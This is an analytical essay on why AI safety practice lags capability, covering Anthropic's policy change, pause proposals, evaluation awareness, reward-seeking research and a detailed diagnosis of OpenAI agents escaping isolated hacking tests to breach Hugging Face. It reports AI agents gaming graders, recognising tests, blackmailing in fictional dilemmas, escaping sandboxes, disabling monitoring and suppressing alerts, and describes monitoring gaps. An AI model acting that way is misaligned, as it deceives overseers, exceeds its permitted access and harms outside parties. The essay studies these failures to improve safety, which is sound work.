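Anthropic has publicly named competition as a reason for changing its safety commitments. Its old Responsible Scaling Policy required it to pause development and deployment if its models would otherwise reach the next level of capability before it had the required safeguards in place. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

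The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, security strong enough to stop most government-backed thieves moved from the first group to the second. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguards already in place, and GovAI points out that the old commitment was never absolute. Since 2024, a footnote had allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards.

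Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused and others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That could be true, but it depends on whether competitors would ignore a pause and how much of Anthropic's safety research needs a frontier model. Anthropic's own progress also puts pressure on its competitors. Every other company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause, even if they would all prefer a slower race.

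Anthropic says the old policy pushed it to develop stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. According to GovAI, the policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause. GovAI's researchers disliked the change in policy at first but came to see it as more honest than keeping a promise the company was unlikely to honour. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing or funding for its safety goals.

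Anthropic loosened a rule and cited its competitors, so the change looks partly like drift by the test that Barkett and colleagues propose for telling drift from learning. Unlike NASA in its slow drift, Anthropic announced and explained the change, and added regular reports on its remaining risks. Outsiders could therefore object, and many did.

### Proposals to slow down together

If slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage, the obvious remedy is for all of them to slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at Davos early in 2026 that AI was progressing too fast and called for regulation to make the leading companies slow down. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that he and the head of Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' involvement. Around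 mid-2026, Anthropic called for an "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the more specific proposal that developers agree on limits to how capable their models may become, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He warned that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027 and make capability grow faster than monitoring improves, according to Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. Sam Altman backed the idea. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

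Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, the perplexity falls to 5. Perplexity is easy to calculate, and it can still track improvement after models have mastered the hardest questions on ordinary tests.

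Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company at the limit could still use it to make its model better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text. These objections concern perplexity, and they don't show that a limit based on several measures couldn't work.

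Enforcement is a bigger problem. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump described as "morally binding". Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* says the accord relies on the industry to regulate itself. A company that suspected a competitor of cheating would still have the same reason to go ahead as it has today.

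Some evidence suggests that a company can slow down briefly even if its competitors don't. OpenAI held back Astra and paused some of its training in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed a training run to strengthen its security. These examples show that a manager can't refuse a two-week delay to fix a monitor simply by saying that competition makes any delay impossible. But the delays seem to have been short, so they don't show that a company could withstand falling a year behind.

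### Organisations that resisted pressure

The safety rules of the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme have survived decades of pressure. On 10 April 1963 the submarine Thresher sank during a test dive, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room. The Navy set up SUBSAFE within months. The programme covers only what keeps water out of the hull and lets a submarine recover from flooding, so that its staff can enforce a limited set of rules strictly.

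For each critical part, someone must provide what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a measurement or test result that another person can check. An engineer's assurance that a weld is good doesn't count. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule needs the agreement of an independent technical authority to approve an exception to the technical rules. Separate safety staff check that everyone has complied, and auditors inspect the shipyards and the programme. Regular training includes the story of the Thresher, to remind people who have never seen an accident why the rules exist.

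Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Since then it has lost only the Scorpion, in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's effect, because newer submarines were also better in many other ways. But six decades without losing a certified submarine is a strong record, and it continued through budget cuts and changes of leadership.

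SUBSAFE also had a serious failure. From 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, faked strength tests on more than 240 batches of steel castings for submarine hulls. The Navy's checks missed the fraud for over 30 years. Requiring evidence makes it harder for a manager to let a problem pass, but someone still has to check that the evidence is real.

AI companies couldn't copy the Navy's programme exactly, because the Navy doesn't compete for customers and engineers know what a sound hull looks like. But a company could give a few basic rules the same protection. It might, for example, forbid anyone to start a training run until an engineer outside the project has tested the stop command and recorded the result. The product manager could not waive the test.

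Outside inspection can also help organisations that do compete. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied workplaces in dangerous industries in California, some of which the state's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but weren't chosen. Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales or jobs or made firms more likely to fail.

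The agency randomly chose which firms to inspect, so this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the case studies. The inspected firms still had to compete for customers, and they became safer without measurable damage to their business. But the inspections prevented only about one in ten injuries, and the inspectors were looking for familiar hazards such as unguarded machines.

There are too few frontier AI companies to repeat the experiment by inspecting half of them, but each has many teams and thousands of training environments. A company could let outside inspectors choose some of these at random, check them for faults such as missing logs or graders that can see a model's reasoning, and return six months later to compare them with the uninspected ones.

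## The rival explanation: the methods do not yet exist

An inspector can check whether a company keeps logs or whether a grader can see a model's reasoning, but nobody has a dependable test for whether a model will behave well when its input suggests that nobody is watching. After David Robinson resigned from OpenAI, he said on The Ezra Klein Show that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering problem. Thezvi quotes him as saying that the trouble is that "we don't know how", not a lack of resources or effort.

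If he is right, the organisational explanations miss the main cause, because even a well-run company wouldn't know how to make its models trustworthy.

Robinson gave some of his reasoning in a WBOI radio interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026). Companies keep models in sandboxes, but they also train them in skills that help them escape. Once a model is better at escaping than people are at containing it, safety depends on the model being disposed to do the right thing.

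Robinson oversaw OpenAI's safety reports, so he was well placed to know what evidence the company had about its models. He is a weaker authority on what research could discover, because he is neither a data scientist nor a programmer, as Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* points out. But researchers say something similar about the most advanced systems. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) calls the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem.

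Robinson's remark was about alignment, which is only one part of safety work. He wanted AI companies to copy airports and nuclear plants on containment and human error, so he evidently thought useful methods existed for those problems.

Ignorance alone doesn't explain a lag, because nobody fully understands why large models become capable, yet companies keep making them more capable. Ignorance might hold back alignment research more than capability research for three plausible reasons: capability researchers can check their results more easily, AI may help them more, and some of what safety researchers discover also makes models more capable.

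### When a good score proves little

Researchers can improve something they don't understand by trying many ideas and keeping whatever raises the score, but only if the score measures what they think it measures. Honesty tests can fail this condition because a model that recognises the test can pass by being honest only until it ends, whereas a model that recognises a mathematics test still has to solve the problems.

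Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but always behaves well when it recognises a test, and it recognises 20% of tests. Testers will see it misbehave in 8% of tests. Its successor misbehaves in 20% of real situations but recognises 90% of tests, so testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of them. Misbehaviour therefore falls by three quarters in tests even though it doubles in real situations.

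Something like this seems to have happened when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* reports that the model appeared to be misaligned 0% of the time, but that it had realised when Anthropic was testing it. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson worries that the latest models may likewise aim for a good score on alignment tests and behave completely differently in real use.

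Capability scores can also mislead, as METR found when GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of its tests. But researchers can usually check whether a program runs or a proof is correct. It is harder to check whether a model was honest for the right reason, because they need to know what it would have done if it had believed something else.

In reinforcement learning, a model can get high scores by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to test which of the two a model has learned.

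To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 model and trained them on invented documents. One copy learned from them that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its programming task.

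A shorter account of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, defines a "grader gap", which for this test is

grader gap = broken promises when the model thinks the grader rewards finishing − broken promises when it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

A version of o3 from early in its reinforcement learning broke its promise 40% of the time in the first case and 24% in the second, a gap of 16 percentage points. A version from late in the same training broke its promise 87% and 9% of the time, a gap of 78 points. If the late version took an ordinary honesty test and worked out that the test rewarded honesty, it might keep 91% of its promises. Testers would be pleased with that score but would learn little from it about how the model would behave elsewhere.

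The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a claim in its instructions or think the claim was a test. They also checked their method on three models, each trained to please either the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the 87% figure doesn't describe any product. The trend was also stronger in some tests than in others. Højmark and colleagues predict that the problem will grow as companies do more reinforcement learning.

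Their results still show why trial and error can fail. When testers find that a model misbehaves, researchers usually train it not to. If the model acts to get the grader's approval, this training may teach it only what the grader approves of in that situation. Its score will improve either way, so researchers can't tell from the score whether the training worked.

But the experiment also shows that researchers can narrow a gap in knowledge. Before July 2026, companies had no good way to measure this tendency. They now have at least a partial one, so a company that doesn't try it on its own models can no longer blame its inaction entirely on the lack of a method.

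### Which research AI speeds up

AI now does much of the work of developing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Anthropic uses "leads" to mean that the AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The company found no area in which Claude worked entirely on its own.

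According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, OpenAI's disclosure the same week covered six incidents in which its models behaved unexpectedly or worryingly, but did not measure automation. OpenAI later published its agents' success rates on research tasks, which show what the agents can do but not how much of the company's research they do.

Neither company's figures show whether AI speeds up capability research more than safety research. There is good reason to expect that it does, because AI agents do best when a computer can score each attempt, and much capability research can be scored this way. Anthropic ran two experiments to test how far agents could get with alignment research.

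The first experiment concerned a problem that OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in 2023. A weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Researchers measure how much of the stronger model's ability the teaching brings out:

performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score).

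If the teacher scores 60, the student could reach 80 with perfect teaching, and it actually reaches 70, the result is 0.5.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97. The agents' best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, although they had developed it on a different kind of task.

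When Anthropic tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems that train its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic tried only one idea, so a better attempt might have worked. But *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were working with. Some also cheated. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer.

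Wen and colleagues chose a problem with a clear score, which they say most alignment research lacks. They concluded that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Since METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed, AI may be least helpful with what is becoming the hardest part of alignment research.

The second experiment was more encouraging. Anthropic asked Claude to fix ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, and gave it several benchmarks for each. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. On deception it closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison was unfair to the researchers, who had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their proposals after seeing the results, whereas Claude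 made more than 150 attempts in one run.

Claude's methods also worked on a commercial model this time. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

Anthropic didn't test whether these improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The experiment also has the weaknesses of its benchmarks. If a model behaves well only because it recognises a test, an agent that tries 150 ways to raise the score may just find the best way to make the model behave well in tests. So AI can speed up safety research a great deal, but only to the extent that people can trust the benchmark scores.

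Anthropic's computing records show no sign that its safety teams are missing out on automation. In the company's sample week in July, safety research used about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research, twice its share of the computing power for all AI research, according to Business Today. Large training runs for new models may explain much of the difference. The shares also don't measure how much progress each kind of research made.

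### Safety work that makes models more capable

Even successful safety research may not narrow the lag if it also makes models more capable. In *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, Remmelt Ellen argues that people who do this work at leading AI companies do more harm than good, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into more useful products, and partly because research into dangerous capabilities can give other people ideas for building them.

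80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, disagreed. It conceded that the line between safety and capability research is "extremely fuzzy", but thought that much of the work that makes models more useful probably doesn't make them more dangerous. Neither side offered measurements, and the answer probably differs between techniques.

The research on weak teachers shows the overlap. It is meant to help people supervise AI that knows more than they do, but success means getting better performance out of a strong model. A general solution would help a company train models for any job where good examples are scarce. Anthropic suggests using such methods to make its AI agents better at planning research projects, which would presumably help with capability research too.

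Other safety work does little to make models more capable. A stop command that reaches every machine doesn't make a model better at programming, and neither does checking that graders can't see the model's reasoning. Capability gains can also help safety work, because a more capable model can be a better monitor or write better examples for alignment training.

The overlap also affects which safety research companies have reason to fund. They will readily fund work that makes their products more useful, because it earns money. Research that only reveals a problem, such as a test of how a model behaves when given cues that it is unmonitored, may get less funding. If so, part of the apparent shortfall in knowledge comes from how companies choose their research, which would make an organisational explanation partly right.

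### How well alignment training works

Kutasov and colleagues provide unusually detailed evidence on the quality of current methods. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models, among others, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations, and the researchers came to think that the models did harm largely because this training hadn't taught them how to behave when they could act on their own.

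The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it made a harmful choice. They averaged the results of three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Tokens of training text | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An assistant declines to do harm in similar dilemmas | About 30 million | 15% |
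| The assistant also explains its values | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More examples with explanations | About 85 million | About 1% |
| An assistant advises users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice worked as well as the largest set of direct examples with about a twenty-eighth of the text, even though giving advice is quite different from the situations in the tests. It also did better on a broader check of the model's behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the model made harmful choices 19% of the time.

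In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

These results count against the sweeping claim that safety methods don't yet exist. Anthropic found a failure, worked out a likely cause and developed several remedies, which it has used in all its commercial models since Claude Opus 4.5. But Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why some of the remedies work. They did most of their experiments on smaller models, and they don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They also can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover.

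Anthropic later looked for misbehaviour in a wider range of simulated workplaces. It found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

Only some alignment training carries over to new situations, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will. They have to try the training and measure the result, so they again depend on tests that models may recognise.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how these problems combine. Anthropic trained it on invented dilemmas similar to its tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. In situations unlike its training, however, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Its good scores may therefore have come partly from recognising tests and partly from practising for them. Anthropic couldn't easily have prevented the model from recognising tests, but it chose to train on material that resembled them. Kutasov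 and colleagues now consider such training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

### Comparing companies

If missing knowledge fully explained the lag, companies with very different practices should lag about equally. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index seems to contradict this, because its experts gave Anthropic a C+ overall and xAI a failing grade. Both companies could read the same published research, so missing knowledge can't explain why xAI did so much less with it.

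But the index is a poor measure of the lag. Its 2025 editions graded companies on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and information sharing. Most of these criteria concern what a company does or publishes. Using a grade based largely on practices to show that practices matter would be circular. A company could write an excellent framework and still have models that its safeguards can't handle.

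The index is more informative when a company that does well in other areas does badly in one. Even Anthropic got a poor grade for its preparation for existential risks. A lack of methods would explain this, but so would competition that discourages every company from doing the work, so the grade alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Tests of the models are better evidence. The AI Security Institute found that some models were much harder to jailbreak than others, so some companies were using weaker defences than others had already built. But testers could still jailbreak every system they tested, which suggests that nobody knew how to build a complete defence.

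Alignment failures seem to be more evenly spread across companies. Kutasov and colleagues note that models from across the industry sometimes did serious harm in the fictional dilemmas. This supports the rival explanation, but less strongly than it would if the companies worked independently. They hire from the same pool of researchers and read one another's papers. If most of them had trained their models to be safe in conversations but not as agents, those companies would have had the same failure and could have reduced it with the same fairly simple change.

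Comparing two models from the same company avoids some of these difficulties. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with different alignment methods, and Opus 4.5 behaved much better in unfamiliar situations. The models also differed in size and other training, so the methods may not explain the whole improvement. But the table above shows large differences between methods even when the model stays the same. So how a company does its alignment work matters, even though nobody has a complete solution.

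### Whether more investment would have produced the methods

A company may lack a method because it didn't pay anyone to look for one. Robinson thinks resources aren't the problem, but Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers is holding alignment back and that they have far more promising ideas than people to pursue them. They had a reason to stress the shortage, since they were arguing for automated researchers. Still, the Superalignment team's struggle to get chips also suggests that companies have left promising research undone.

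Some of the recent progress also came from small projects. The experiment with nine agents cost about as much as a used car, and Anthropic's most efficient training set contained only three million tokens. If small projects can still produce important results, the field probably hasn't run out of easy discoveries, and more researchers would have made some of them sooner.

But researchers choose problems they think they can solve, and they are more likely to publish successes than failures. A few successes that took little work are therefore weak evidence of how much work the hardest problems will take. If a line of research needs 20 years of one person's work, and the work can be divided perfectly, a team of two would take ten years and a team of ten would take two years. If the idea is wrong, the larger team will only find that out sooner.

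Earlier spending also couldn't have produced everything researchers know today. For their experiment, Højmark and colleagues needed versions of a model from different stages of its reinforcement learning, and the model had to be capable enough to reason about its grader. Researchers could have developed some of the ideas years ago, but they couldn't have run the experiment before such a model existed. For problems that appear only in the newest models, the most a company can do is start work as soon as it sees them and give the researchers enough time.

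The company decides whether they get that time. A missing method explains why a safeguard doesn't exist, but not why the company trains or releases a more capable model without it. In the essay that thezvi quotes, Robinson says the new science must come before AI companies create significantly more capable systems. A company that followed this advice might wait a long time for the science and make slower progress on capability, but its models' capabilities would not exceed its ability to keep them safe.

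## A worked diagnosis: OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its AI models could hack. The agents running on those models were supposed to work alone and offline. Instead, hundreds of them got onto the internet, worked together and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website people use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had safeguards that it used elsewhere but not on these tests. Its training had also given one model habits that nobody yet knows how to prevent reliably. The incident therefore gives some support to both the organisational explanations and the rival one.

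Two reports appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's own technical report covers the attack, the company's response and its plans. OpenAI had also invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study the agents, and their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents reasoned and worked together. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so nearly everything the public knows about the company's decisions comes from the company.

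### What OpenAI knew, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, they began leaving each other messages on a shared internal service | |
| Late May | They reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access |
| 27 June | They used the message board during a hacking test | A security alert led responders to the test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
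| 4–6 July | They overloaded the shared service, which crashed | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, then rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | They got back online and set up a new message board | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on the 7th |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
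| 19–21 July | They gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, connect them to Hugging Face and announce its involvement |

According to Wijk and colleagues, of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack. Most seem to have been looking for information about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat without being disqualified. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they were trying to avoid, so the break-in didn't help them.

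People at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem well before the attack. One team saw agents exchanging messages in late May, and responders found the message board again on 27 June. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of incident detection and response didn't know about the board or what the agents' messages meant. They seem to have treated the crash as an ordinary security problem. OpenAI repaired the service, then restarted tests on a model that had learned to abuse it.

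### Sorting the contributing factors

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names several factors that contributed to the incident. The clearest is that OpenAI didn't run its monitors of models' reasoning on these tests. The monitors already covered many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, so OpenAI didn't lack the method. OpenAI says the system it had in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

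That estimate is probably too favourable. By then, OpenAI's researchers had used what they learned from the incident to make the monitor better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the July version might have missed some of it. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and on 27 June the staff who received one let the test continue.

The tests also ran without safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. Customers' agents get standing instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model can review risky actions before they happen. In later trials, agents were more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters that refuse hacking requests, because it wanted to know how well the models could hack. But that reason doesn't apply to every safeguard, since testers can let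 an agent attack its assigned target and still block it from attacking anything else.

Instructions alone might not have been enough. Wijk and colleagues report that agents whose task instructions limited them to one specified weakness went to great lengths to get around this limit.

Many of the tasks were also too hard, or impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that couldn't succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to succeed.

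Proving a task impossible can be difficult, but OpenAI could have used its own records to set aside the tasks no model had solved, or at least to monitor them more closely. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way, which is more than the 22% of tasks no model had solved. Either the estimate is too high, or models had solved some tasks in unintended ways, which OpenAI's scoring didn't check for.

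The isolation of the tests depended on a shared service with flaws that nobody knew about, so OpenAI couldn't have fixed those flaws in advance. But security engineers have long assumed that any single barrier may fail, and they put independent barriers behind it. OpenAI had tested this setup and believed it was secure. After the attack, it removed the service from the environment, so the tests evidently didn't need it.

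The model's training is the most likely case of a knowledge shortfall. About 95% of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that complex cheating had become more common during one of the model's training runs, and that the training had sometimes rewarded it. Serious cases of unauthorised communication had also increased. OpenAI thinks the model had been taught to collaborate in approved settings and then also did so when it was supposed to work alone.

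Nobody has a method that reliably prevents this. But OpenAI found the increase by searching records it already had, so it might have noticed earlier if it had looked. It still wouldn't have known how to fix the problem, but it could have kept the model out of hacking tests.

Some agents refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to use a hacked application to email a dataset's owner and ask for access. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that alerted anyone. Some saw no easy way to do so. OpenAI could give its agents a simple way to report trouble, but nobody knows how often agents like these would use it.

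The following table assigns each factor to an explanation. The confidence column says how well the public evidence supports that assignment.

| Factor | Type of shortfall | Explanation | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors didn't cover these tests | Execution | Process, perhaps resourcing | They already ran elsewhere, and OpenAI extended them within weeks | High that a known measure was missing, low on the reason |
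| Product safeguards were off | Execution, partly by design | Process | Agents attacked infrastructure far less often with them on | Medium |
| Many tasks had no known solution | Execution | Process and tooling | 93% of the tasks discussed had never been solved | Medium |
| Isolation relied on one shared service | Mostly execution | Process | OpenAI later removed the service, but its flaws were new | Medium |
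| Early warnings didn't stop the tests | Execution | Process, perhaps training | Staff saw the messages in May and June, but leaders didn't know | High |
| The model learned to cheat and to join other agents | Mostly knowledge | Missing methods | The behaviour grew during training, and no reliable cure exists | Medium |
| OpenAI couldn't quickly find and stop every copy of the model | Execution | Tooling | It found another copy on 29 July | High, but this affected only the response |
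| Too few staff or chips | Unknown | Resourcing | Neither report mentions a shortage | Public record can't settle it |
| Staff lacked relevant expertise | Unknown | Training | Neither report describes the responders' preparation | Public record can't settle it |
| Haste or competition | Unknown | Outside pressure | OpenAI restarted the tests quickly but hasn't said why | Public record can't settle it |

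The last three rows matter because they could explain the others. OpenAI may have limited its monitoring because it thought these tests were low-risk, or because monitoring them would have used chips that researchers wanted for other work. Outsiders can't tell which from the limit alone. A rejected request for wider monitoring that stated the reason would show which it was.

The decision on 27 June is similarly ambiguous. OpenAI says misbehaviour by agents doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and the company is now writing rules for when staff must escalate it. This suggests the on-call staff had no clear rule to follow. They may also have lacked experience, as David Robinson's criticism of the company suggests. But an experienced engineer without the authority to stop a test might have given the same advice.

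### What the later changes reveal

The months after the break-in provide a rough test of the table. If OpenAI could fix a weakness within weeks, it probably already knew how. If a problem continued after the company had put money, staff and attention into it, the lack of a known method becomes a better explanation.

Some changes took only days. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off most of the test environment's network access and began removing the shared service. By 18 August, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. In October, it said it was monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. These changes support the view that the original gap was an execution shortfall.

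OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is a false alarm. Someone therefore has to show that it is safe to continue, as Barkett and colleagues recommend, whereas on 27 June someone would have had to argue for stopping the test. The rule covers only the most severe alerts, however, and OpenAI hasn't said whether the one on 27 June would have qualified.

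The pause in training is harder to interpret. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold after that. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the company's first pause in AI development over safety concerns. But OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also concluded that Astra might have reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, though Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra wasn't involved in the attack on Hugging Face. The pause therefore had at least two causes, and nobody outside the company can tell whether OpenAI would have paused training because of the break-in alone.

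The pause may also have slowed OpenAI less than it seemed to. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that after the August restrictions, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by about 59% in a week. Chips assigned to other models rose by about 17%, which made up for most of the decline, so researchers could keep working on something else. That makes the pause weaker evidence that OpenAI was willing to sacrifice progress, though the security work is no less useful.

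Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that the length of a pause matters less than whether a company gives itself "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, according to Axios. By that measure, the hold on the largest run is more encouraging than the two-week pause, because OpenAI said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead.

Outside scrutiny took longer to arrange. In mid-November, four months after the break-in, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to serve as embedded assessors, which are outside organisations that work within the company. They can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Negotiating access and confidentiality takes time, so the four-month wait isn't evidence that the science was missing. It does show that changes limiting a company's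 control over information can take longer than changes to its software.

When OpenAI launched Astra in early September, it said the model still sometimes tried to evade human oversight, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. By then the company had been working urgently on the problem for more than a month. This fits the table's judgement that the model's behaviour reflects a knowledge shortfall, although a month is little time to change a nearly finished model.

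Other evidence is mixed. METR's October 2026 review found gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says that OpenAI disclosed the same month that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An agent's attempt to disable monitoring may reflect a deep alignment problem, but whether it has the permissions to succeed is an ordinary question of access control, so the same incident can involve both kinds of shortfall.

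The quick repairs show that OpenAI had the technical ability to make these changes, but not that the changes would have been easy to get approved before the break-in. After a break-in, everyone agrees that a risky service has to go, but a month earlier, removing it would have inconvenienced researchers for no visible benefit.

### A similar failure at the AI Security Institute

The incident that made the AI Security Institute (AISI) pause its riskiest tests happened in the same month. In its *Incident Report*, AISI describes a hacking test it ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press for its approval. A human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence that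 any of the 19 actions had caused real harm.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. It misbehaved in nine of its 43 runs (21%), while GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in one of its 35. The 21% isn't a reliable estimate of how likely Mythos 5 is to attack strangers, because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used what it had left behind.

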